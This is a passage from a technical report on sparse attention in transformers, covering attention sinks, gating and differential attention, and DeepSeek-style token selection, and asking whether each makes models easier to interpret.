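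Meister and colleagues suggest that forcing attention to be sparse makes the model spread information over more of its internal vectors, but their evidence for this step is less clear. In five of the six pairs of models, the entropy behind each vector was slightly lower with sparsemax. They also report a strong negative correlation between the sparsity setting and the entropy of word importance, and interpret it as entropy rising with sparsity. But larger values of the setting mean sparser attention by their definition, so a negative correlation means that entropy falls as attention gets sparser. Either a sign is wrong or the result contradicts their suggestion. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because the entropy was high at every setting.

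The study is part of a dispute that began in 2019. By its account, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith reached similar results. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the other measures aren't ground truth either, so a weak correlation doesn't disqualify attention as an explanation. Meister and colleagues found no support in their classifiers for a common hope that exact zeros would settle the matter by narrowing a decision down to a few words. They do cite a contrary result from Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparse attention made explanations of a model's decisions more useful.

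Later work on language models answers part of the objection. The problem with the classifiers was that the encoder had already mixed the words before the sparse attention read from it. If attention is sparse in every layer, one can trace the mixing too. In the addition models of *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), first-layer attention reads from vectors that contain only their own token, so an edge from the answer to a digit leads to that digit alone. The first layer's open edges then show what else the vectors read by the second layer can contain. Gao and colleagues address the objection differently in their string-closing circuit, where they identify the neurons that write to the vector at the quotation mark and then ablate them. Neither study treats an attention weight as a measure of a word's importance.

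The objection still largely applies to larger models. Each token in the retrained OLMo-7B has about 36 to 72 open edges per layer, summed over the heads, so after two layers its vector could in principle depend on all 512 tokens of the context. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits attention-sparse training with making attention patterns interpretable, which is a weaker claim than the one Meister and colleagues tested. The long-context results for entmax don't address the objection, because they measure how well a model predicts and retrieves. The specialised heads in the translation models don't address it either, because Correia and colleagues describe where those heads attend and explicitly leave aside explanations of the model's predictions. A fairer version of Meister and colleagues' test would use entmax in every layer of a language model and measure how many words influence each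 vector that its heads read.

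## Letting a head attend to nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to 1 under both softmax and entmax, so a head that attends to opening quotation marks must put its weight on other tokens when the text has none. If those tokens have ordinary value vectors, the head adds an irrelevant average of them to the residual stream. Most trained transformers avoid this by putting much of the weight on the first token, called an attention sink, and giving it a small value vector.

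*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for this effect. In long texts, the first token often received more than half of the 4,096th token's attention in every layer except the bottom two. Llama 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, puts almost 80 percent of its attention on the marker at the start of a typical prompt. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists the same behaviour in BERT, mixture-of-experts models and vision transformers.

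### What a sink hides from the reader

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 30 percent of its attention weight on average over 64 tokens. By this measure, 77 percent of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99 percent of those in Llama 3 8B had a sink. The text hardly matters, since 91 percent of the Llama heads still had a sink when the input was random tokens. In the Llama model, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the output.

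An attention sink therefore makes a head look more selective than it is. Suppose a head gives 56 percent of its weight to a first token whose value is zero and spreads the rest evenly over 255 others. The effective number of tokens is about 23, even though the head's output is 0.44 times the plain average of all 255 value vectors. Low entropy can mean that a head has picked out a few relevant tokens or that it has found none, and distinguishing the two requires looking at the value vectors. The lower entropy that Muhtar and colleagues measured in models trained on longer sequences could partly reflect stronger sinks.

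Ablating the first token also needs care, because the method affects the result. Setting the token's value to zero changes little, because the value is already small. Removing the token from the softmax increases every other weight. If the token held 80 percent of the weight, the others become five times as large, and the head writes a strong average of tokens it had been ignoring. Language models fail when software drops the first few tokens to save memory, and *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* attributes this to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator.

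### How models build a sink

In GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2, the first token's residual vector contains a few "massive activations", channel values roughly 100 times as large as those at later tokens. One channel in GPT-2 reaches about 3,000. Scaling that value up increased attention to the first token in 99.9 percent of the heads and positions tested in layers 4 to 11, and scaling it down reduced that attention. The large values build up gradually over the layers of Gemma 2 but appear suddenly in an early MLP block of Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 also puts more of its attention on the first token than Gemma 2 does.

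Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the cause of attention sinks in the smallest GPT-2. Its queries include a learned constant, $b_Q$, which adds $b_Q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$ to the score of token $j$. This term is the same for every current token, so a key that points in the direction of $b_Q$ receives attention from all of them. The first layer's MLP turns the embedding of position 1 into a vector with massive activations, and the key matrices of later layers turn that vector into a key that points in this direction.

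They tested this account under ten conditions, using 300 short passages of English, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The table gives the average attention weight on position 1 from tokens in the second half of each text, over layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's word embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
| Three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
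| $b_Q$ set to zero | 0.251 |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 |
| First position embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 |

Uniform attention would give the first token about 0.034 here. The sink therefore depends on the position, not on which word is there. Without $b_Q$, the first token still gets seven times its uniform share, so $b_Q$ explains only part of the sink.

Other models must build their sinks differently, since many have no query constant and Gu and colleagues found sinks even in models without position embeddings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that a repair aimed at one component may not work in another architecture. But all these architectures use softmax. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with a separate sigmoid for each token, whose weights need not add up to one, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18 percent to below 1 percent in models of about 60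 million parameters. Dividing the sigmoids by their sum brought sinks back in 30 percent of heads. The unnormalised version had slightly lower loss than softmax at this size and slightly higher loss at 1 billion parameters (3.10 against 3.07).

The causal mask seems to determine which token becomes the attention sink. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a GPT-2 model trained without the mask over the first ten tokens. One token still dominated attention in that model, but it was the fifth token instead of the first.

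A sink also shrinks the mixture of tokens that a head adds to the residual stream, though it doesn't eliminate it. A head that sends most of its weight to a token with a tiny value vector leaves the residual stream almost unchanged, and some researchers think models learn sinks to limit dense mixing in this way.

### Sink-like heads in models with several residual streams

Some newer models have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek's V4 uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which run several streams in parallel and mix them with learned matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one. A 2026 comparison of two small four-stream models with an ordinary model found that copying heads kept their usual diagonal stripe in the attention pattern, but previous-token heads did not. The previous-token heads, identified by ablation, put their attention weight in vertical columns, as sinks do,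 so anyone sorting heads by pattern would have dismissed them as idle.

The evidence for this is weak. The test removed each head in turn and measured how much worse the model predicted a sentence about Mary and John, in which both names recur. Many kinds of heads could help with that sentence, so some of the sink-like heads may have a different function from the one proposed. The experiment did not examine what these heads copy. Still, it gives a reason to ablate a head before treating a column in its attention pattern as wasted weight.

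### A constant in the denominator

The simplest remedy is to add a term to the softmax denominator that absorbs attention weight that would otherwise go to real tokens. Evan Miller proposed adding 1 in 2023. In two GPT-2 models trained for *From Attention to Activation*, the first token received 46 percent of all attention without this change and 4 percent with it. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues use a more general form, a learned constant $e^b$, which their bracket circuit uses as a threshold.

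Suppose ten tokens all have a score of 0 and the sink score $b$ is 5. The exponentials of the tokens add up to 10 and the sink contributes 148.4, so the context gets

$$\frac{10}{10 + 148.4} = 6.3\%$$

of the weight. Now let one token's score rise to 8. Its exponential is 2,981, and the share of the context becomes

$$\frac{2{,}981 + 9}{2{,}981 + 9 + 148.4} = 95.3\%.$$

The head is nearly silent until a token scores well above the sink, and then it passes almost the full value on.

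In general, if $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials over the visible tokens and $p_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight, then

$$A_{ij} = p_{ij}\,\frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^b} = p_{ij}\;\sigma(\ln Z_i - b).$$

The constant multiplies every weight in the row by the same number between 0 and 1, so it doesn't change the ratio between any two weights or set any weight to zero. When the context gets 6.3 percent of the weight, that 6.3 percent is still spread evenly over all ten tokens.

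The effect also depends on context length. With $b = 5$ and every score at 0, the context gets half the weight at 148 tokens and 98.5 percent at 10,000, so a head that was quiet on short texts becomes active on long ones even though nothing in the text matches its query. To stay quiet on long texts, the head has to lower its scores or learn a larger constant.

OpenAI's open-weight models, released in August 2025, already use this constant. *gpt oss* describes it as a learned bias in the softmax denominator of every head. Half of the attention blocks attend only to a window of 128 tokens, which limits the number of competing tokens. The other half can attend to up to 131,072 tokens, where the dilution of the sink could matter.

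Even with its built-in sink, gpt-oss still uses the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) measured the 20-billion-parameter version and found that these sinks strengthen and weaken from layer to layer, possibly because the windowed layers often can't reach the first token. The paper suggests that the model may still need the first token because it can supply a fixed vector for a head to add when it has nothing else to attend to. The built-in sink has no value vector, so it can only take weight away.

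Gu and colleagues got a cleaner result by adding a learned key with a value of zero, which makes the sink's score depend on the current token's query. Sinks on the first token disappeared, 73 percent of heads formed a sink on the extra key instead, and the loss stayed about the same. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value, the weight moved back to the first token. This fits the idea that heads put spare weight where it has little effect on the output, but the models had only about 60 million parameters.

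Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, object that a learned constant is the same for every input and therefore gives a head limited control. That is true of $b$, though the worked example shows that the total weight on the context can still vary widely with the scores. They propose multiplying the softmax weights by a factor $\alpha$ computed from the current token and then adding the same amount to every token:

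$$A_{ij} = \alpha_i\, p_{ij} + \frac{\bar\alpha - \alpha_i}{N}.$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is a running average of $\alpha$ and $N$ is the number of keys. If $\alpha_i = 0.5$ and $\bar\alpha = 0.8$, the head outputs half of its usual result plus 0.3 times the plain average of all the values. With the formula as written, the weights add up to $\bar\alpha$ whenever all $N$ tokens are visible, whatever $\alpha_i$ is. A head with a low $\alpha$ therefore falls back on the plain average instead of outputting close to nothing. Bae and colleagues report more stable training, better downstream scores and less weight on the first token, along with higher attention entropy. The added average also makes edges harder to trace.

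No comparable measurements exist for the interpretability of denominator constants. The closest is a remark by Gao and colleagues that sinks made their attention circuits cleaner, but they did not quantify the effect.

### A gate on the head's output

A gate leaves the softmax alone and shrinks what comes out of it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants at Alibaba's Qwen group. Their best one computes

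$$h_i = W_O\Big(g_i \odot \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij}\, v_j\Big), \qquad g_i = \sigma(W_g\, x_i),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel. The gate has one value between 0 and 1 for each value channel of each head and depends on the current token. Unlike the gates that Draye and colleagues put on single edges, it acts after the head has already mixed the tokens.

The table shows results for mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens. Each model has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active on each token.

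| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per value channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| One per value channel, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| One per value channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

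In one layer, the first token's share of attention fell from 83 to 4 percent. A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact (last row), so heads evidently stop using the first token once they have another way to output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues write that gates on the values, or gates shared between heads, do not reduce attention to the first token, but in their figures both cut it by more than a third. Gating the values also lowered the largest activations from about 1,050 to 125 while a considerable sink remained, so a sink does not require massive activations.

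The best gate lowered the loss by 0.045 nats per token. Extra parameters explain only part of this, since using the same number of parameters to add heads lowered it by about 0.012. The gain was smaller in a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, where gating lowered the loss by 0.008 nats after 3.5 trillion tokens. The MLP blocks in that comparison were narrowed to keep the parameter count equal. Gates improved training stability more clearly. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model without gates failed to train, while the gated one reached its best perplexity.

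Qiu and colleagues call the gates sparse because most of their values are close to zero. But a sigmoid never reaches zero, and the softmax weights behind the gate still add up to one. The weight that used to go to the first token now goes to other tokens, and the gate then shrinks the result, so the attention pattern alone can mislead a reader. If a head gives 90 percent of its weight to one word while its gate is at 0.01, the pattern shows a clear link to that word, but the head passes on less than 1 percent of the word's value. In an ungated model, a reader could at least have seen from the column at the first token that the head was idle. A useful picture of a gated head has to show the attention weights multiplied by the gate.

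Gating each channel separately also complicates the OV circuit. In an ordinary head, $W_O W_V$ is one fixed matrix. Qiu and colleagues consider this a weakness, because two matrices in a row can express no more than a single matrix of limited rank. Their gate puts a nonlinear step between the two, so the copying matrix becomes $W_O\,\text{diag}(g_i)\,W_V$ and changes with the current token. A single gate per head mostly avoids this complication, because it multiplies $W_O W_V$ by one number and leaves the directions it reads and writes unchanged. In the 15-billion-parameter models, it added 1.6 million parameters, compared with 201 million for per-channel gates, and its perplexity was only 0.03 higher. It looks like the better choice for a model that people intend to interpret, though the main experiments measure only prediction, stability and the behaviour of activations, not whether circuits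 become easier to find.

Sources also disagree about how much the original sink harms a model. A head with nothing to read loses nothing by putting its weight there, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) treats the 46.7 percent as reading capacity wasted on a meaningless marker. On a long-context benchmark, the gated and ungated versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained on. Qiu and colleagues then extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, and the scores fell to 58.8 and 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding.

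### Subtracting a second attention pattern

*Differential Transformer* (2024) tries to cancel unwanted weight. Each head computes two softmax patterns from separate queries and keys and subtracts one from the other:

$$D_{ij} = A^{(1)}_{ij} - \lambda\, A^{(2)}_{ij}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ is learned and starts at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in deep ones. The idea of subtracting one pattern from the other comes from noise-cancelling headphones. If both patterns give similar small weights to irrelevant tokens, the subtraction removes most of that weight, while a relevant token with a large weight in only the first pattern keeps most of it.

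If the first pattern has the earlier weights of 0.449, 0.368 and 0.183, the second gives each token a weight of one third, and $\lambda = 0.8$, then subtracting $\lambda$ times the second pattern from the first gives 0.182, 0.101 and −0.084. The least relevant token now has a negative weight, so the head subtracts its value. Subtraction also shrinks small weights, so a token with weight 0.001 in both patterns keeps 0.0002. But it rarely removes an edge, because a token's weight is exactly zero only when its first weight is exactly $\lambda$ times its second, which almost never happens. Negative weights also leave the effective number of tokens undefined, because entropy requires nonnegative weights.

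Of the remedies here, this design is the least able to let a head attend to nothing. The weights in a row add up to $1 - \lambda$, but the design rescales each head's averaged value to a standard length before multiplying it by the output matrix. Two patterns that nearly cancel therefore still produce a vector of about the usual size. At best, an idle head could output the same vector every time, which later layers might learn to ignore.

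The differential transformer seems to concentrate attention on the right text. In a retrieval test with the answer at the end of the context, it put a normalised attention score of 0.40 on the answer and 0.01 on irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for an ordinary transformer. When asked for two of six numbers hidden in about 4,000 tokens, it was right 85 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the ordinary transformer. The paper also estimates that a differential model needs only about 65 percent of the parameters or training tokens to match an ordinary one. However, the comparison of model sizes trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on about 10 billion tokens. The largest therefore saw less than one token per parameter, which is far too little to settle how fully trained models compare. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*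 (2025) reports that the method uses considerably more computation and memory in practice, even with the same number of parameters.

Later papers disagree about what the second pattern does. *Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) keeps the noise-cancelling account and assigns fewer heads to the noise pattern than to the signal. *NDT* (2026) rejects that account and proposes that the two patterns specialise in different aspects of the text and should be combined constructively. Its evidence comes from sentiment analysis, a much narrower setting than language modelling. The disagreement matters for interpretability because a second pattern that carries information doubles the number of patterns to explain in every head, whereas one that only cancels noise needs little explanation of its own. To help decide between the two accounts, one could replace the second pattern with an average one and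 check whether the model loses specific abilities or only becomes slightly worse everywhere.

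## Sparse attention built for speed

Most of the designs so far still compute a score for every visible token, so attention takes about as much computation as before. Engineers also remove attention edges, but they do it to make long texts faster and cheaper to process. Their methods put exact zeros in the attention patterns of models with hundreds of billions of parameters, far larger than any model that interpretability researchers have retrained to get such zeros.

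### Why full attention is expensive

The number of attention edges grows with the square of the text's length. A head has 32,896 edges over 256 tokens and about 2.1 billion over 65,536. While a model trains or reads a prompt, the processor handles many tokens at once, and its arithmetic speed is the main limit. Generation is limited by reading memory instead, because the model produces one token at a time and for each one must reread the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, estimate theoretically that attention takes 70 to 80 percent of the generation time at a context of 64,000 tokens.

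The simplest remedy is a fixed window, in which each token attends only to the most recent ones. A window of 128 tokens keeps 0.1 percent of a 131,072-token context. It needs no selection step, and a reader knows every possible edge in advance. But each layer extends a token's reach by at most 127 positions, so in a 40-layer model with only such windows, tokens more than about 5,000 positions back could not affect the output. Designers therefore combine windows with full attention in other layers, as in Gemma 2 and gpt-oss, or have the model select distant tokens by their content.

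### Spark Transformer: half a key as a filter

Choosing tokens by content requires scores, and computing all the scores is part of the cost that the engineers want to avoid. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, reduce this cost by splitting each query and key in half. The first halves give a rough score $a_{ij}$ for every visible token. Only tokens that pass a threshold go on to the second step, which computes a score $b_{ij}$ from the other halves. The weight of a kept token is

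$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \in S_i} e^{a_{il}}}\;\ln\big(1 + e^{\,b_{ij}}\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of kept tokens. The second factor is always positive but can be close to zero, so the weights need not add up to one and a head can in principle output almost nothing.

Sorting the scores to find the top $k$ is slow on the chips used for training. Spark Transformer estimates the cutoff for the top $k$ from the mean and standard deviation of a row's scores, assuming they follow a normal distribution. To keep 256 of 8,192 tokens, it sets the cutoff 1.86 standard deviations above the mean. The standard approximate top-$k$ method slowed training more than tenfold, while this one added very little training time.

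Because the threshold is an estimate, the number of tokens kept can be above or below the top-k budget. If one token scores 10 and the other 8,191 score 0, the threshold is about 0.2 and only one token is kept. If a tenth of the tokens score 1 and the rest score 0, the threshold is about 0.66 and 819 are kept. The paper describes 256 as a maximum and reports lower averages, but the formula alone doesn't enforce that limit.

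The team trained a version of Gemma 2 2B with this attention and with only 8 percent of MLP neurons active per token. It closely matched the original on standard benchmarks while using 2.5 times fewer operations per token, counting the savings from both the MLP and attention. Text generation was up to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core processor and up to 1.40 times as fast on a small graphics card.

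For one head of size $d$ with $n$ visible tokens, full attention takes about $4dn$ operations and Spark attention takes about $dn + 3dk$. With $n = 8{,}192$ and $k = 256$, this is a 3.7-fold reduction. Computing the rough scores used to choose which tokens to read accounts for 91 percent of the remaining operations.

### DeepSeek's designs, from blocks to an indexer

Yuan and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, chose to select whole blocks of tokens. Graphics processors read adjacent data much faster than scattered data, and neighbouring tokens often have similar attention scores. For each current token, their design runs three kinds of attention side by side:

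1. **Compression.** A small network turns each stretch of 32 tokens into one key and one value, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens. The head attends to all of these summaries.
2. **Selection.** The attention weights on the summaries, added up over the 16 heads in a group, rank blocks of 64 tokens. The heads then read 16 blocks in full. These always include the first block and the two most recent ones.
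3. **Window.** The heads also read the latest 512 tokens.

A learned gate between 0 and 1 scales each of the three outputs before the model adds them. At a context of 65,536 tokens, a head reads about 4,094 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones. Yuan and colleagues estimate from the amount of memory read that text generation would be 11.6 times as fast at this length. Measured at the same length, attention ran up to 9 times as fast in the forward pass of training and 6 times as fast in the backward pass.

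They trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way from the start, along with an ordinary one. On nine general benchmarks, the sparse model averaged 0.456 and the ordinary model 0.443. On a set of long-context tasks, the sparse model averaged 0.469 and the ordinary model 0.437. When they imposed exact top-k selection on the ordinary model after training, its long-context score fell to 0.423. The sparse model had evidently adapted to its restrictions, although its summaries also gave it access to text that top-k selection discards.

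The summaries ease a problem with top-k attention, which gives dropped tokens no gradient. A block that the head doesn't select still contributes through its summary, so training can raise its rank. But every token except the newest ones, which the window covers, goes into a summary with a positive softmax weight, so the head is not isolated from unselected text.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) drops the blocks and summaries and selects single tokens with a small extra module, the "lightning indexer". Each layer's indexer has its own queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$ and computes

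$$I_{ij} = \sum_{h} u_{ih}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{ih} \cdot k^I_j\big),$$

where $h$ runs over a few indexer heads and the factors $u_{ih}$ depend on the current token. The layer's main attention heads all read the 2,048 tokens with the highest totals, and they apply an ordinary softmax to these.

DeepSeek added the indexer to a model already trained with full attention. For the first 1,000 steps, it trained only the indexer, to match the layer's own attention, summed over all heads and normalised. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The resulting model performed about as well as its predecessor, and scored four points higher on one independent test of long-context reasoning.

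An indexer that matched its target perfectly would include any token that receives a large share of even one head's attention weight. Suppose a layer has 128 heads. A token with more than 6.25 percent of one head's weight has more than 1/2,048 of the summed weight, so it must be among the top 2,048. Tokens with smaller shares may be left out, and the real indexer only approximates its target. After the first stage, the indexer's training loss covers only the tokens it has selected, so if it misses a relevant token, the loss doesn't directly correct the error in that row.

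Yuan and colleagues had tried a related method for blocks, also with scores trained to imitate attention, but it gave a higher loss than their own design. In V3.2, the imitation loss updates only the indexer, not the main model, which may partly explain why imitation worked there.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token. This takes little compute per token, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the total also grows with the square of the length and becomes a significant share of attention compute in long contexts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the number of candidates by merging every four tokens into one entry before the indexer scores them. V4-Pro keeps 1,024 entries, and the smaller V4-Flash keeps 512. These layers alternate with layers that compress every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries. Both kinds also attend directly to the latest 128 tokens. At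 a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 needs, and V4-Flash needs 10 percent.

Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), removes the layers that attend to every compressed entry and lets some layers reuse the selection of an earlier one. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to one million tokens raises its operations per generated token by only a quarter. DeepSeek trained it with sparse attention from the first step, whereas V4-Flash used full attention for its first trillion tokens. A large model can therefore be strong even when it starts sparse, despite the risk of cutting edges before heads have learned to use them. Because DeepSeek also changed the data and much of the architecture, the results don't show whether a dense start would have been better.

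### How much of the context remains

The table gives the share that each budget keeps for the last token of a long context.

| Design | Context | Kept by selection or window | Share | Other access to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark Transformer | 8,192 tokens | about 256 tokens | 3.1% | None in the same layer |
| Native Sparse Attention | 65,536 tokens | up to 1,536 tokens | 2.3% | Summaries of the whole context |
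| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 131,072 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 1.6% | None in the same layer |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,048,576 tokens | 1,024 of 262,144 entries | 0.39% | Compressed entries in alternate layers |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,048,576 tokens | 512 of 262,144 entries | 0.20% | Compressed entries in alternate layers |

The V4 rows leave out the 128 recent tokens, which add only 0.01 percent.

These shares depend on length. V3.2 keeps half of a 4,096-token context and all of a 2,048-token one. Its budget would remove no edges from the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which mostly read 256 tokens, or from the OLMo-7B model that Draye and colleagues retrained on 512. Over a full context of 131,072 tokens, V3.2 keeps 3.1 percent of all edges, because early tokens have fewer than 2,048 others available. That is about seven times the 0.44 percent left in OLMo-7B.

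Comparing percentages greatly understates the difference for someone who has to explain a head. Each token in the retrained OLMo-7B has one or two open edges per head, while a late token in V3.2 has 2,048. The models and text lengths differ, but the gap is so large that it mainly reflects the different purposes of their sparsity. Limiting each token to 2,048 edges reduces the computation attention needs, but leaves far too many edges for a person to examine one by one.

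### What the selection does for a human reader

Exact zeros do help somewhat with tracing. At the end of a full context in V3.2, a reader can rule out 98.4 percent of the earlier tokens as direct sources for a layer's attention output. The selection also limits dispersion, because the softmax covers at most 2,048 tokens however long the text becomes. If one token's score is higher than all the others by the same margin, that margin must be 7.6 for the token to get half the weight, compared with 11.8 when the softmax covers 131,072 tokens.

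Within the selected set, softmax still gives every token a positive weight. By the earlier calculation, averaging Spark Transformer's 256 tokens fills 92 percent of a sparse residual stream's channels, and averaging 2,048 would fill essentially all of them. Tokens given zero weight can also still affect the output through earlier layers. Each of the 2,048 selected tokens may have attended to 2,048 others in the previous layer, so two layers are enough for the output to depend on the whole context.

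Draye and colleagues considered using top-k attention to make models interpretable but rejected it for two reasons. A good value of $k$ is hard to find, and one that is too low can harm performance. More fundamentally, the model cannot choose a different $k$ for each head and context, a flexibility they consider crucial for keeping performance. They also object to fixed patterns, because a hand-designed window does not reflect the computation the model has learned.

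The circuits of Gao and colleagues illustrate the second reason. The head that closes a string needs only one token, the opening quotation mark. With $k = 2{,}048$, it would keep up to 2,047 other edges that contribute little but that a reader would have to check. The head that estimates how deeply a list is nested needs an even average over the whole context. Its scores are all tied, so top-k selection would keep an arbitrary subset of tokens and could miss the brackets the head has to count.

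The first reason is weaker, since researchers could train models with several values of $k$ and compare them, though this would take considerable compute. The second does not apply to every method that limits the number of tokens, because entmax and Spark Transformer's estimated threshold both let the count vary with the scores. Ram and colleagues found that models with top-k attention learned faster on most of their small tasks, but faster learning does not make the selected edges easier to explain.

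Blocks and compression make it even harder to tell which tokens mattered. When Native Sparse Attention selects a block of 64 tokens to include one name, it also includes the other 63. The head can then give the name most of the weight, so the softmax may recover some of the lost detail. A compressed entry in V4 is harder to interpret because it combines values from eight tokens, with separate weights for each channel, and the attention pattern shows only the weight on the whole entry. To find out which word mattered, a reader also has to trace the compression.

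A head can also ignore every token that the indexer selects, so the selected tokens are only candidates. V4 allows this through the same kind of learned sink constant as gpt-oss, and *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) does so by combining an indexer with output gates.

### Explaining the selector

*AttentionIndex* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's indexer has its own query and key projections, separate from those of the main attention, so a reader needs one explanation for why a token was available and another for why a head used it. V4's indexer has 64 heads per layer. Each head's score is multiplied by a factor that comes from a plain linear map. If the factor is negative, a strong match in that head lowers the token's total score.

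Whether a token is selected also depends on how its indexer score compares with those of other tokens. A token outside the top 2,048 has no effect on the softmax denominator, which avoids the leak in the gated attention of Draye and colleagues. But if its score rises enough to enter the set, another token has to leave. A full explanation of a missing edge therefore covers the other tokens' scores as well as the token's own.

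Sparse attention may also make some things easier to interpret. All the main heads in a V3.2 layer share one selection, so each layer has a single list of candidates for each token. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers select strongly overlapping sets, and V4.1-Flash makes some layers use identical ones. A researcher could then explain one selection and apply the explanation to several layers. The indexer's scores might also roughly show which tokens a layer attends to, since DeepSeek trained V3.2's indexer to imitate the combined attention of the layer's heads.

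The losses, benchmark scores, operation counts and speeds above don't show whether these models have smaller or clearer circuits. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) comes somewhat closer with a test on V4-Flash, in which a declared set of context positions limits what the indexer may scan and how much of the compressed cache the other layers read. The declaration would at least show a reader which parts of the context the model could consult. But the test measures the number of scanned positions and the quality of the answers, and a head doesn't necessarily use every position that is scanned.

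A direct comparison would repeat the circuit searches of Draye and colleagues on two models trained the same way, one with full attention and one with an indexer. The texts would need to be much longer than the indexer's budget, because the indexer removes nothing from texts that fit within it.

### One retrieved token can be enough in theory

A budget of 2,048 may be far larger than a model needs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that transformers with softmax attention and low numerical precision can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. The transformer writes out intermediate steps as text, and its depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

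They first build a transformer with "hardmax" attention, which shares the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. In their construction, either one token has the highest score or all the tied tokens have the same value vector. Reading any one of them gives the same output as averaging them, so each head needs to read only one token per query.

To replace hardmax with softmax, the construction multiplies the queries and keys by a constant that widens the gaps between scores. If $\beta$ is the gap between the highest score and the next lower score, the attention weights under softmax and hardmax differ in total by at most $2n\,e^{-\beta}$. For 131,072 tokens, a gap of 17.1 keeps the difference below 1 percent. The construction can reach such a gap with moderate weights because its query and key entries are all −1, 0 or 1, which keeps distinct scores well apart.

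The simulation uses more layers in place of some averaging. It has to track the position of the machine's read-write head, which moves along the tape. Earlier constructions recovered this position in a single layer with uniform attention over previous tokens, much as the bracket circuit estimates nesting from an average. Brösamle and Eckstein instead add up the head's movements over a sequence of layers, and use another sequence of layers to search for the latest symbol written at a given place. Each edge is simple, but a reader has to follow a longer path.

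They claim only that such transformers exist, and training may not find them. Their Sudoku experiments used ordinary softmax attention, so they don't test whether a model can learn with one token per query. The theorem does rule out the objection that a budget as small as one token per head would in principle prevent a transformer from carrying out general computation. Experiments would have to show whether a language model of practical size could predict text well under that limit.

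### Overlap with capabilities research

Work on how attention behaves has already helped people build faster models. Yuan and colleagues plotted the attention patterns of their ordinary 27-billion-parameter model and saw that high scores cluster in blocks, which they say inspired their design. *DeepSeek-V4* credits its learned softmax constant to OpenAI and to the study that introduced the term "attention sink". Neither came from a safety project, but an interpretability team could have made the same observations.

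You et al. mention in a paper about speed that active neurons may correspond to concepts, which could help people understand and steer a model. Draye et al. borrow from work on speed when they describe a FlashAttention-style version of their gates.

The rest of the argument is this report's own analysis, which these teams do not state. One reason for hope is that shared methods could make interpretable designs cheap to adopt. DeepSeek trained an existing model on more than 900 billion tokens to change its attention, because the change lowered the cost of running it. A developer who already trains with an indexer could add a penalty on the edges among the selected tokens without overhauling the model again. Weight-sparse training makes models far more expensive to run, so developers have no comparable commercial reason to use it.

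But speed stops being a reason to make attention sparser long before a person can read the result. In the formula for Spark attention, cutting the budget from 256 tokens to 16 saves only another 8 percent of the attention operations, because scoring all the candidates takes most of them. Efficiency can also favour designs that are harder to read, such as V4's compressed entries. A developer would need to value interpretability for its own sake to go from thousands of edges per token to a handful.

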